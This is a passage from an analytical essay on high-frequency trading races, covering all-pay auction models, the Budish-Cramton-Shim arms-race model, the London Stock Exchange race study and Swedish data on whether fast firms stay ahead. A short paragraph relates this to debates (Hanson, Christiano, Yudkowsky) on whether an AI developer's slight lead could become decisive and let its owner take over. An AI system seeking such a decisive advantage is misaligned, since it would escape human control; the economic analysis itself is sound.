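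The stronger side wins whenever the weaker side stays out and half the time when the weaker side competes, or about 52% of the time overall. Its expected winnings are 55 and it spends 50 on average, so it nets 5. Together, the two sides spend an average of 97.6.

The same formulas give the results for other edges:

| Value to the stronger side (100 to the weaker) | Stronger side wins | Total spending | Stronger side nets |
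|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 105 | 52% | 97.6 | 5 |
| 120 | 58% | 91.7 | 20 |
| 150 | 67% | 83.3 | 50 |
| 200 | 75% | 75 | 100 |

Every contest in the table is winner-take-all, yet the results change only gradually as the edge grows from zero. The stronger side nets exactly the difference between the two values. With an edge of 5, it would win about 524 of 1,000 contests. The Herfindahl index of the two sides' wins would be 0.501, barely above the 0.5 for two identical firms.

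Baye and colleagues show that a difference in ability works the same way as a difference in value, so the example applies even though two trading firms would normally place the same value on a dollar. Suppose the prize is worth $100 to both firms, but one can buy any given amount of speed for 4.8% less. That firm again wins 52% of the time. Together the firms spend about $95.20, and the more efficient one keeps the remaining $4.80.

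Adding rivals doesn't help the leader. If three or more equal competitors enter, their total spending still equals the value of the prize on average. If one competitor is stronger than several equal challengers, its expected profit is still its lead over them. A competitor that values the prize at 90 doesn't bid if its rivals value it at 105 and 100. Hillman and Riley used this to explain why few groups lobby for some political favours and why they spend little compared with what the favours are worth. Few entrants and low spending may therefore mean that one side is far ahead, and heavy spending suggests that the rivals are close.

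In both Ho and Stoll's dealer model and an all-pay auction, the leader's profit equals its advantage over the second-best competitor. The rest of the gains go to investors as better prices when dealers compete on price, but competitors spend them on the contest when they race.

### When the rival cannot buy the lead

These results assume that the weaker side can match the stronger one by spending more. Giving the stronger side a head start, while keeping the values at 105 and 100, shows how much this assumption matters. The weaker side must then spend a certain amount just to draw level, and only spending beyond that puts it ahead.

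| Cost of drawing level | Stronger side wins | Total spending | Stronger side nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 97.6 | 5 |
| 25 | 55% | 72.8 | 30 |
| 50 | 64% | 48.2 | 55 |
| 100 or more | 100% | 0 | 105 |

In the last row, the weaker side would have to spend the entire value of the prize to draw level, so it gives up. The stronger side then has no need to spend anything and keeps all 105. The table shows what a lead would cost to close, not how long it is in time. A one-nanosecond lead is safe if it would cost 100 to close, while a one-millisecond lead that would cost 25 to close brings in 30.

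A lead may be impossible to buy because one firm owns the only suitable site, has exclusive legal rights to a technology, or is doing something its rivals don't know about. Shortage of money can have a similar effect. If the weaker side can raise only 20, the stronger one can bid just over 20 and keep about 85. In these terms, Hanson's claims about leaks and Christiano's about slightly worse versions mean that catching up will be cheap. Yudkowsky thought it might be impossible. He distinguished technologies in which sharing discoveries keeps competitors together from those with "upward cliffs", where one more discovery lets its owner take over if it chooses, and he placed AI in the second group.

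For leads to be competed away, the contest also has to start afresh each time. If winning one round lowers a firm's costs or makes it faster in later rounds, a first round that it had only a 52% chance of winning could decide all the others. Competitors who foresee this will spend more on the first round, because its prize includes the later ones. Two equal firms racing for permanent control of a market worth 1,000 will spend 1,000 between them on average, so neither can expect a profit, but one of them will still own the market.

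That matters more for power than for profit. If rivals competing for a decisive strategic advantage could match each other's spending, a slight leader would have little better than even odds of winning it, but one of them would still win.

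## The view that being first pays, but most of the prize is spent on the race

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim accept that the first firm to arrive takes the whole prize, and they expect a new prize to appear whenever prices jump, however fast the firms become. But they expect the firms to spend the prize on the race. They derive this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) from a model of one exchange where all firms are equally clever and have the same information.

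### One quote and several snipers

In the model, investors arrive at random times, are equally likely to want to buy or sell, and trade immediately at the price on offer. There are also N trading firms, which trade only for profit. The share's value follows a public signal, such as the price of an index future, that jumps at random times. Every firm sees each jump at the same moment. One firm keeps an offer to buy and an offer to sell in the book, equally far from the current value, and the other N − 1 wait to snipe them. Because the exchange handles messages one at a time, each jump starts a race. The firms are equally fast, so each is equally likely to win.

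Suppose 100 investors a day each trade 100 shares of a stock whose value jumps by 5 cents 25 times a day, and one firm quotes prices one cent either side of that value. Each investor pays the firm $1, or $100 a day in total. After each jump, a sniper who trades against the old quote for 100 shares gains 4 cents a share, the 5-cent jump less the one-cent margin. That is $4 a jump, so sniping every jump would earn $100 a day. With five firms, the one that quotes loses four races in five, so it takes in $100 from investors, loses $80 to snipers and keeps $20. Each of the four snipers wins a fifth of the races and also earns $20.

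At any other price, some firm would want to change roles:

| Distance of quotes from the value | Investors pay | Sniping is worth | Quoting firm earns | Each sniper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | $50 | $112.50 | −$40 | $22.50 |
| 1 cent | $100 | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| 1.5 cents | $150 | $87.50 | $80 | $17.50 |

At half a cent, the quoting firm loses money and would rather snipe. At a cent and a half, quoting pays so much better than sniping that a sniper would offer investors a slightly better price and become the quoting firm.

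To get the general rule, write I for what investors pay and S for the total gain from sniping. The quoting firm earns I − S(N − 1)/N and each sniper earns S/N. These are equal only if I = S. With s for the spread and J for the size of a jump, the first equilibrium condition, for each share on offer, is

(investors per day) × s/2 = (jumps per day) × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

The last two factors are the probability that a jump is big enough to make the quote worth sniping and the average gain when it is.

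This condition doesn't depend on the number of firms. Two firms would earn $50 each and ten would earn $10 each, but investors would pay $100 either way. In older theories, a dealer needs a spread to cover the cost of holding shares or the risk of trading with someone better informed. This model includes neither, so the spread exists only because a rival may act first on news that everybody has.

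### Where the $100 goes

Now suppose that a firm can pay $20 a day to be fast, and that a fast firm always beats a slow one. If all five firms stayed slow, each would win a fifth of the races and keep its $20. But if only one firm paid for speed, it would win every race and earn $80 after that expense. A slow firm earns nothing once its rivals are fast. So all five pay, and each spends the whole $20 it wins on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

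If anyone can enter, firms keep arriving until a share of the prize only just covers the cost of speed. Writing c for that cost gives the second equilibrium condition, again for each share on offer:

N × c = (investors per day) × s/2

Total spending on speed equals the gain from sniping, which is also what investors pay. If that gain is $100 a day, ten firms enter when speed costs $10 a day and four enter when it costs $25, so they spend $100 in total either way. Equal rivals in an all-pay auction also spend the full prize on average, but they choose how much to bid, while these firms choose only whether to pay a fixed price.

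Faster technology doesn't shrink the prize, because delay appears in neither condition. If every firm's response time falls from ten milliseconds to ten microseconds, the stale quote lasts a thousandth as long, but it is still wrong by 4 cents when the first message arrives. The size of the prize depends on how often and how far values jump and on how much investors trade.

### The S&P 500 future and its matching fund

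Budish, Cramton and Shim tested this on the S&P 500 futures contract, which trades in Chicago, and the fund that tracks the same index in New York. When one price moves before the other, a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, quotes an example from their data. At 1:51:39.590 one afternoon, the futures price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points, and the fastest firm could profit by buying the fund and selling the futures contract. About 89% of the opportunities began with a move in the futures price.

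The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Firms had become about 14 times as fast at closing the gap, but the profit on each opportunity stayed roughly level. It should have fallen if competition had been eroding the prize. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. The three economists valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

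Their figures are good evidence that the profit from being first persists, but much weaker evidence that firms spend it on the race, because the figures measure profit before subtracting the cost of cables and computers.

Kuhle doubts that the prize is as fixed as Budish, Cramton and Shim's model implies. Their model takes price jumps as given, whereas in Kuhle's an investor causes them by splitting a large order between two exchanges. One half arrives first and moves the price there, and a fast firm then reaches the second exchange before the other half does. An investor in Albany, New York, might need 51 milliseconds on average to reach New York City and 103 to reach Chicago, with wide variation, while a high-frequency firm can send news between the two cities in about four. Kuhle calculates that a fast firm could arrive ahead of the second half 96% of the time. If investors could choose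 when their orders execute, setting a time 150 milliseconds after sending would make both halves trade together more than 99% of the time. That would remove some prizes, but official announcements and other public news would still leave quotes out of date.

### Where spending on speed is visible

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) notes that trading firms keep their investment in speed private, and studies a similar race in which outsiders can see the spending. The race takes place on Arbitrum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger of transactions. Messages to Arbitrum take unpredictable routes, so a faster connection does little to help a trader be first. Instead, traders send many copies of the same transaction and hope that one gets through in time. They pay a fee for each failed copy, and the failed copies stay visible to everyone.

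Arbitrum later began to auction a 200-millisecond head start. The highest bidder gets it for one minute and pays the second-highest bid. Compared with similar networks, duplicate transactions then fell and the platform's revenue rose. Traders had been spending part of the prize on duplicates, and when they could buy priority directly, they paid the platform for it. Capponi and Zhu cite an earlier study in which a small number of traders dominated the use of the head start, so selling priority openly didn't distribute the wins more widely.

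Researchers can also measure spending on speed in laboratory experiments. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes a market in which participants decided before each round how much of their money to spend on speed. After the experimenters added a delay that could make speed less useful, participants still spent 66% of what they had, 12% less than before. These results show people spending heavily to be first, but they don't show whether real trading firms spend nearly everything they win.

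### When large institutions buy speed and small ones leave

Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), in *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, also conclude that traders spend too much on speed, but the institutions in their model differ in size. An early version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2011), explains the reasoning in detail. Each institution has its own reason to buy or sell, such as tax or the need to offset a risk, and larger institutions trade in more markets. Speed costs every institution the same fixed sum. A fast institution sees news before slow ones do and always finds someone to trade with, while a slow one sometimes finds no one.

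Write φ for what a fast institution earns in each market, ψ for what a slow one earns, and C for the cost of speed. An institution that trades in n markets buys speed if

n(φ − ψ) ≥ C

Large institutions pass this test first because they spread the cost over more markets. As more of them become fast, prices get worse for everyone else. A seller, for instance, asks for more because the buyer may have already seen good news. Eventually slow institutions may stop trading altogether.

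In one of the paper's numerical examples, news raises or lowers an asset's value by $1, an institution's own reason for trading is worth 90 cents, and a slow institution finds a trading partner 90% of the time. Each institution trades one share per market, and speed costs $2.

Becoming fast costs an institution $2. If nobody is fast, every institution earns 81 cents a market, and one that became fast would earn $1. The largest institution trades in ten markets, so it would gain only $1.90 from speed, and nobody invests. But if everybody else is fast, a slow institution earns nothing, while a fast one earns 45 cents a market. Even the smallest institution, which trades in about eight markets, would give up about $3.70 by staying slow, so they all invest. Either outcome sustains itself once institutions expect it. When all are fast, they earn a little over half as much per market as when all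 are slow, before paying for speed.

Biais and his co-authors add another way for an arms race to start: institutions may invest in speed mainly because they expect others to. In their model, unlike Budish, Cramton and Shim's, speed also has a benefit, because fast traders complete some beneficial trades that slow ones would miss. They therefore favour taxing investment in speed over banning fast trading.

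Their model produces concentration without a runaway leader. The big institutions are fast because they were already big, and any other institution of the same size can buy the same speed. An observer who saw a few large, fast firms doing most of the trading could easily conclude, wrongly, that a small lead in speed had made them large.

### Unequal firms and restricted entry

Real firms differ in skill, and free entry removes the profit only of the last firm to enter. Suppose one of the five firms in the $100 example has better engineers and wins 36% of the races, while the others win 16% each. When investor payments equal the gain from sniping, a firm earns its share of race wins times the prize, whether it quotes or snipes. If speed costs each firm $16 a day, the five firms together spend $80 of the $100. The four ordinary firms break even and the best one keeps $20. The Herfindahl index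 of race wins is 0.23, compared with 0.20 for five equal firms, so one firm could be taking all of the net profit in a market that looks almost evenly divided.

Entry is also limited. In slides for *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2012) mention a planned transatlantic cable that would cost $300 million and cut the round trip between New York and London from 64.8 to 59.6 milliseconds. Only a handful of trading firms would have access to it. If only three firms could buy speed in the example, at $20 each, they would each win $33 and keep $13. In London, Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses. That is hard to reconcile with open entry, though high costs alone could also keep the number of firms small.

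Even without barriers, firms may leave some of the prize unspent if the contest works like a raffle. Five equal firms competing for $100 would each spend $16 and keep $4 on average. The result that firms spend the whole prize depends on new firms entering until that $4 is gone.

### Speed as protection for market makers

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* concludes that greater speed does not lead market makers to offer investors better prices. A faster firm loses less because it cancels more of its stale quotes in time, but it can also snipe faster. *Liquid Speed* (2019) models two firms that choose how much speed to buy. Extra speed raises a firm's chance of escaping a sniper by exactly as much as it raises its chance of sniping successfully, so quoting becomes no more attractive relative to sniping, and the quoted price stays the same.

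But this balance depends on firms being able to switch roles, and MacKenzie's interviewees described teams and whole firms that specialise. Suppose market makers in the $100 example can't snipe, and undercut one another until they just break even before paying for technology. A maker that wins a fifth of its races has to set its prices 0.83 cents from the value, while one that wins half can set them 0.56 cents away. So when firms specialise, investors do gain if makers become faster relative to snipers.

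Other models also leave room for such gains. *Do High Frequency Traders Need to Be Regulated?* cites work by Jovanovic and Menkveld in which fast traders are more willing to trade because they can change their quotes quickly and so lose less to better-informed traders. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), Menkveld and Zoican found that a faster exchange widens the spread only if news is frequent enough relative to trading by investors. *Trading Speed Competition* argues that firms may even buy too little speed, because they don't count the benefit to the other side of the trade. When a market maker watches the market more closely, the traders who take its offers are more likely to complete a trade, and closer watching by those traders helps the market maker in the same way. The paper finds that underinvestment is likely if each additional trade is worth as much as the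 last, but that an arms race is much more likely if extra trades are worth less and less.

Evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads doesn't settle whether Budish, Cramton and Shim's claim is right. Replacing people with computers can save investors money even if replacing those computers with slightly faster ones doesn't. A test of the claim would have to separate the effects of these two changes.

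### What each view predicts

Applied to trading, the three views lead to different expectations:

| View | Concentration | Persistence | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small lead becomes decisive | One firm's share of race wins and profit keeps rising | The same firm stays in front, and rivals eventually give up | The leader's profit grows and its rivals' profits disappear |
| Leads are competed away | Several firms remain, and none takes most of the profit for long | An edge lasts until rivals copy it or hire the people who understand it | Trading revenue falls as investors get better prices |
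| Firms spend the prize on the race | The number of firms depends on the prize and the cost of speed, and may be small | A firm keeps its place only by continuing to spend | Trading revenue holds up, but technology costs absorb most of it |

A high Herfindahl index is poor evidence of a decisive lead. If speed cost $50 a day in the $100 example, only two firms would enter. They would split the races equally, giving an index of 0.5, and neither would make a profit. Better evidence would have to show the same firm pulling further ahead for years and keeping its winnings. Such a firm would also have money to spend on gaining power outside trading, unlike firms that spend nearly all their winnings on keeping up with rivals.

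Low profits after costs could mean either that competition has passed the gains to investors through better prices or that firms have spent them on an arms race for speed. Trading revenue before technology costs helps distinguish the two. It should fall in the first case, and hold steady while technology spending rises in the second.

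## What happens in a single race: evidence from the London Stock Exchange

If a slight lead were enough to capture most of the prize, one firm would win most of the races. Checking this requires a record of who lost, which the public data feed leaves out. The exchange's own message log includes the losers because it records every message from a trading firm and every reply. Aquilina and colleagues believe they were the first researchers to use such a log. Two of the three worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, which used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. Their study first appeared in January 2020, and the final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

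The log contains about 2.2 billion messages and covers the shares of the 350 largest listed UK companies, the FTSE 350, on 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. A single clock timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network. This is the right point to measure who won a race, because a firm's spending on speed has no effect on its message after that.

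### How the study identifies a race

A race in the study has four features:

- At least two participants, who may be separate desks of one firm, act on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- Either one tries to trade while another tries to cancel, or at least two try to trade.
- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
- They act at the same time.

No two messages arrive at exactly the same time, so the researchers asked whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. A second message that arrives within 179 microseconds of the first must therefore be a response to something else, presumably the same news. This window is longer when the exchange is slow. It averages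 about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

Coincidence could explain only a small share of these races. If messages arrived at random, two that might be competing would land within 200 microseconds of each other about 1.4 times a day in a typical FTSE 100 share (one of the 100 largest). The study found 537 races a day. Real orders come in bursts, which makes coincidences more common, but even if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour and the window were always 500 microseconds, chance would produce only about 13 a day.

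### Short races for small prizes

The 537 races a day work out to about one a minute. The next 250 companies averaged 70 a day each, and a quarter of them had hardly any. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, but the median gap was 46 microseconds and the average was 79.

In about 4% of races the loser's message actually reached the outer wall first and then fell behind in the gateways.

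Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Each race was valued by comparing its price with the midpoint between the best bid and ask ten seconds later. The average prize was about half a tick, or £1.85 per race, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. A race at the 90th percentile was worth three ticks. In 29% of races the winner was losing money after ten seconds, because the price hadn't moved far enough to cover the cost of trading.

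About 71,000 races a day at £1.85 each total about £132,000. That is 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of everything traded, or £42 on every £1 million. The cost is 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. Investors paid about 3.2 basis points in spread on those trades, so the study calculates that eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. It estimates that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

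### How the wins divide

The study doesn't name the firms, but it ranks them by the share of FTSE 100 races they won. It also gives the share in which each was the first to fail:

| Firm | Races won | Races in which it was first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 to 6 together | 28% | 22% |
| All others | 18% | 15% |

No firm won a quarter of the races. The firm with the most wins won 54% of the races in which it was either the winner or the first to fail, and the firm with the second most won 40% of its own such races. These figures overstate how often the two firms succeeded, because they leave out races in which the firm came third or worse, and the average race had about three participants. The Herfindahl index of wins is about 0.13, roughly what eight firms with equal shares of the wins would produce. If the leading firm's wins were worth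 the average amount, it earned about £22,000 a day from FTSE 100 races on this exchange, before paying for its technology.

Each race had a clear winner, but knowing who won one race did little to help predict who would win the next. Luck may be part of the reason, as in the 4% of races where the gateways reversed the order. Firms may also specialise. One might usually be first with news from Chicago and another with price changes on rival exchanges in London, so the totals would not show that each kind of race had a dominant firm. The researchers didn't sort races by the news that set them off, but suggested doing so in later work.

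The top six firms won 82% of races, and the gap between them and everyone else was much larger than the gaps among them. In *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) report that in about 48% of the volume in races, one of the six took an offer from a firm outside the group. In about 32%, the six took offers from one another. Four of the six were mainly snipers, which took five times as much as they offered. The other two both took and offered a good deal.

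Budish, Cramton and Shim's original model doesn't predict this, because its fast firms do all the quoting. But the $100 example from the previous section also works with a slow market maker. If it quotes one cent either side of the value, it collects $100 a day from investors and loses the same amount by losing every race. It breaks even because it hasn't paid for speed. The five fast firms all snipe and earn $20 each, as before.

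Fast firms lost money too when a rival sniped their quotes. On quotes that traded in races, the top six lost 1.7 basis points on average and other firms lost 1.9. Both groups made a small profit on quotes that traded outside races. The top six tried to cancel more often, in 35% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 8% for other firms.

Other evidence suggests that speed helps far more against slow traders than against fast ones. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), a paper on price differences between exchanges, cites research on dark pools, private venues that often take their prices from public exchanges. The research found that when those prices were out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of the trades. Even though high-frequency traders as a group almost always win these trades, a single firm can still lose about half its contests with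 others in the group.

The London method detects a race only if at least one participant tries and fails. If a firm is so far ahead that its rivals can see they are too late and send nothing, the log contains only an ordinary trade. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this. Their finding that no firm dominates therefore applies only to contested races, and they may have missed the trades in which one firm's lead was greatest. Nine weeks of data also can't show whether the leader kept its place, which is easier to judge from longer records of Swedish shares and US futures.

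### How firm the totals are

The amount at stake depends heavily on what counts as "the same time". The researchers repeated the analysis with other definitions:

| Definition of a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all volume | Cost in basis points | Saving without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two participants within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three participants within the standard window | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
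| Two participants within the standard window | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two participants within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two participants within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The average prize stays close to half a tick in every two-participant version, so the finding that stakes are tiny is much better supported than any of the totals. A wider window includes slower losers, but also more participants who may have been reacting to later news.

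FIA EPTA, an industry association of 28 European firms that trade their own money, thought even the standard window was far too wide. Its reply to the study, *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”* (2020), argued that in about 70% of the races nobody tried to cancel, so the owner of the offer must have been happy to trade. Counting only races with a cancellation, and leaving out the closing auctions, where such races can't happen, reduced the UK prize from £60 million a year to £13.5 million. Adding a 50-microsecond limit reduced it to £3.1 million.

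The rarity of attempted cancellations is weaker evidence than it looks that owners were happy to make these trades, because they lost money on them. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that slow firms rarely try to cancel because, by the time they realize an offer is stale, the exchange has already told them it is gone. When the researchers allowed three milliseconds, they found about 85% as many races with an attempted cancellation as there were races of all kinds in the main analysis. They add that only data from the slow firms' own programs could confirm their explanation.

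The median gap between winner and loser is 46 microseconds, so the 50-microsecond limit removes close to half the races. FIA EPTA supported the limit partly by misdescribing 46 microseconds as the most common gap. It argued more convincingly that two orders can arrive close together without being responses to the same news. For example, a large investor may split an order between exchanges, and a fast firm that sees one part trade elsewhere may send its own order to London when the other part is already on its way. This resembles the split order in Kuhle's model, and the study would probably record it as a race between equals even though only the fast firm was racing.

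The association also objected to valuing races at the midpoint, since a firm can't necessarily trade there, and to ignoring fees. The researchers answer that snipers also post quotes, so they can often close a position without paying the spread. They add that the exchange charged high-volume firms 0.15 basis points for a trade that takes an offer, compared with an average race profit of 1.66 basis points. The 17% saving might not reach investors, because the calculation assumes that competition makes market makers pass on whatever they no longer lose to snipers. The association suggested that market makers might keep that money.

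The data were already old when the study came out. In 2015 the exchange notified the two parties to a trade before everyone else, a head start that the researchers measured at about 12 microseconds. The exchange later changed this, which could have removed some races because the head start was longer than the most common winning margin. It probably didn't remove most of them, because the best price on the relevant side had moved in the preceding 100 microseconds in only about 14% of races. This suggests that news from outside the share's own order book usually set off the races.

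The worldwide figure is the weakest. It is London's 0.42 basis points multiplied by the value of share trading on other exchanges, and three US exchange groups account for about 58% of the result, although the data contain no US trades. According to FIA EPTA, London handled about 2.6% of the world's electronic share trading. In the United States the same share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so there may be more stale prices to race for, while other countries may have fewer. The estimated range for 2018, $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, reflects only the different definitions of a race, not the differences between countries. The range also excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

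In its objections, the association did not dispute how the wins were divided among firms. It even argued that the races didn't affect ordinary investors because the same few firms kept winning and losing. But firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that traded in races, and some of those offers may have come from brokers' programs working for investors.

### Race measurements since London

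Aquilina and colleagues hoped that regulators elsewhere would repeat the study. Nobody appears to have done so for another stock exchange, and most later researchers have had to use public data, which show only the winners.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) uses such data for US shares, including Pfizer. A fast firm typically needed about 29 microseconds to see a change in the book and get an order back to the exchange. About a quarter of events followed the previous one in less time than that. Some of these events came from rivals responding to the same signal, and others were unrelated orders that happened to arrive together. According to the paper, modelling who wins, and how often, would require private exchange data.

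*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in Nasdaq index futures in Chicago, where the matching engine often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. These gaps between transactions aren't comparable with London's gaps between winners and losers, and the paper deliberately leaves open why the orders arrive so close together. The trade publication Global Trading, in *The need for speed*, reports that for futures on Germany's DAX index, the share of trades modified within a millisecond rose from 11% in 2019 to over 17% in 2024. Firms evidently kept getting faster after 2015, but neither source shows whether the wins became more concentrated.

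Blockchains are an exception because anyone can see the failed attempts. Capponi and Zhu found that after Arbitrum began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, traders without it failed more often when several traders wanted the same opportunity. The head start is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in London, and a rival can't overcome it by buying slightly better equipment.

*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked sequences of linked arbitrage trades on two cryptocurrency exchanges. Over time, the profit per sequence fell, and more of the volume went to sequences with very short delays between trades. The paper suggests that competition had increased, though traders may also have learned to send the second order before the first was confirmed. By contrast, Budish, Cramton and Shim found that profit per opportunity stayed steady in arbitrage between the S&P 500 future and its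 matching fund.

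## Whether the fastest firms stay ahead: evidence from Swedish shares and US stock futures

Nine weeks of data on races in London were too little to show whether the leading firm kept its place, but a Swedish dataset covers five years. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) follows 16 HFT firms in 25 large Swedish shares from January 2010 to December 2014. EU rules require financial firms to report their trades, and the Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, gave the researchers reports that identify the traders. All 16 firms operate internationally and none has its headquarters in Sweden, so the results probably don't reflect anything peculiar to that country. The *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis* published a revised version under the same title in 2019.

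### Measuring speed from pairs of trades

The reports show only completed trades, not who lost a race, so the researchers had to infer each firm's speed. Suppose a firm has an offer to sell in the order book and someone accepts it. The firm may take this as a sign that the price is about to rise and send an order to buy. The time between the two trades covers the exchange's message to the firm, the firm's decision and the order's trip back to the exchange.

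The researchers collected every case in which a firm took a standing order within one second of having one of its own taken by another trader, in the same share and on the same exchange. They measured each firm's speed each month by the time that only one in a thousand of its cases beat. This captures a firm's best speed, which matters more in a race than its typical speed. The times contain some noise because the data supplier stamped each trade when the report of it reached the supplier's servers. As a check, the researchers counted how often each firm was first in the queue after a price level had emptied, which requires no clock, and got similar results.

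The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for the five fastest firms started above 1,280 microseconds and was close to the fastest firm's by 2014. The slower firms didn't speed up, and the average across all firms stayed near 25 milliseconds. About half the firms seem never to have tried to be among the fastest.

### What first place was worth

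Baron and colleagues estimated how daily trading revenue, before any costs, depended on a firm's speed rank that month. They adjusted for other differences between firms, such as how long they held their positions:

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (kronor) |
|---|---|
| Outside the five fastest | 10,894 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| Fastest | 50,984 |

Being in the top five was worth an extra 15,451 kronor a day, and being first was worth another 24,639. The fastest firm's total was about $6,500 a day at the late-2014 exchange rate.

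A firm's speed in microseconds also predicts its revenue, but only if the calculation leaves out rank. With rank included, absolute speed makes no detectable difference, just as in a single race. The premium for first place is much less certain, because the standard error is about half the estimate. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 49,000 kronor.

About 12 of the firms were active in a typical month. If each had earned the average for its rank, the fastest would have taken 22% of the revenue, the next four 45% combined, and the other seven the remaining third. The most successful firm in London won a similar share of races, 21%, although races won and revenue are different measures.

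The fastest firms earned more because they traded more. The leader traded about 680 million kronor of shares a day, compared with about 200 million for a firm outside the top five. The leader did not reliably earn more per krona traded. Speed apparently let it reach more of the same opportunities without making it better at predicting prices.

### Two chances to overtake

Faster firms might earn more for some other reason, such as better programmers. To test this, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection, in March 2011 and September 2012. Customers who already had the best connection could choose whether to upgrade, and only about half of them bought the second upgrade straight away. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues found that the buyers were mainly market makers, who used the extra speed to lose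 less to better-informed traders.

In 2011 two firms moved up the speed ranking and three moved down. In 2012 one moved up and one moved down. All the others kept their rank. The researchers compared the last full month before each upgrade with the second full month after it:

| | Revenue per day before (kronor) | Revenue per day after (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| The three firms that moved up | 9,537 | 52,770 |
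| The four firms that moved down | 31,557 | 32,811 |

The firms that moved up had been earning less than a third as much as the firms that moved down, and within two months they were earning 60% more. Evidently, an ordinary competitor could overtake its rivals by using a connection that the exchange also offered them. Losing rank did surprisingly little harm. The firms that moved down traded about 11% less but earned slightly more than before.

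Seven firms are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Firms also chose whether to upgrade, so those that did may have had the most to gain. The paper probably overstates its precision too. It gives a standard error of 6,533 kronor for the difference between the two groups' gains, but the standard errors it reports for each group separately would combine to about 15,000.

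### How long a lead lasts

To measure persistence, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations each firm's monthly revenue was above or below that month's average. On average, 0.631 of this gap remained a month later, so a firm one standard deviation above average in March would, on average, be 0.631 standard deviations above it in April.

If a lead kept shrinking at that rate, 40% of it would remain after two months, 25% after three and 0.4% after a year. It would halve in

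ln(0.5) / ln(0.631) ≈ 1.5 months

or about six weeks. That would make a lead in this business very short-lived.

But the daily figures rule out this simple decay. The persistence of revenue from one day to the next was only 0.235. A lead that shrank to 23.5% of its size every day would be gone within a week, leaving nothing to measure a month later. The daily figure is low because a single day's revenue depends heavily on luck. A month averages out much of that luck, but the rest still makes real leads look shorter than they are.

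Suppose a fraction s of the variation in monthly revenue comes from real differences between firms, and the rest is luck that doesn't carry over. If a fraction ρ of each real lead survives each month, the measured persistence is s × ρ. Several very different combinations give 0.631:

| Variation due to real differences | Real lead surviving each month | Time for a real lead to halve |
|---|---|---|
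| 100% | 63% | 6 weeks |
| 80% | 79% | 3 months |
| 70% | 90% | 7 months |
| 65% | 97% | 2 years |
| 63.1% | 100% | Never |

In the last row, some firms are permanently better than others, and all other differences in revenue come from luck. Measured persistence would then be 0.631 both from one month to the next and from 2010 to 2014. Comparing revenue over longer gaps, such as one January with the next, would show which row is closest to the truth, but the paper compares only consecutive days and months.

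The daily figure narrows the range a little. If luck were independent from day to day and every day counted equally, a daily persistence of 0.235 would mean that real differences made up about 87% of the variation over a 21-day month. A real lead would then halve in a little over two months. But a few volatile days may produce much of a month's revenue, which leaves more luck in the monthly totals. If a month contained only five or six days' worth of independent results, the daily and monthly figures would fit permanent differences. So six weeks is too short an estimate of how long a lead takes to halve, but the data are compatible with anything from a couple of months to many years.

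A firm can lead in revenue every month without being the fastest, because a large firm can earn more than a small one by trading more. Revenue per krona traded, which removes most of the effect of size, had a monthly persistence of 0.106, too low to distinguish from zero. The paper doesn't report how often the same firm was the fastest. Its evidence for persistence is about which firms earned the most, and the upgrades are its only direct evidence on whether firms kept their speed rank.

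### Three or four equal firms

Baron and colleagues calculated a Herfindahl index of the firms' revenue for each half-year. It ranged from 0.275 to 0.354, roughly the level for three or four firms with equal revenue, and showed no trend over the five years.

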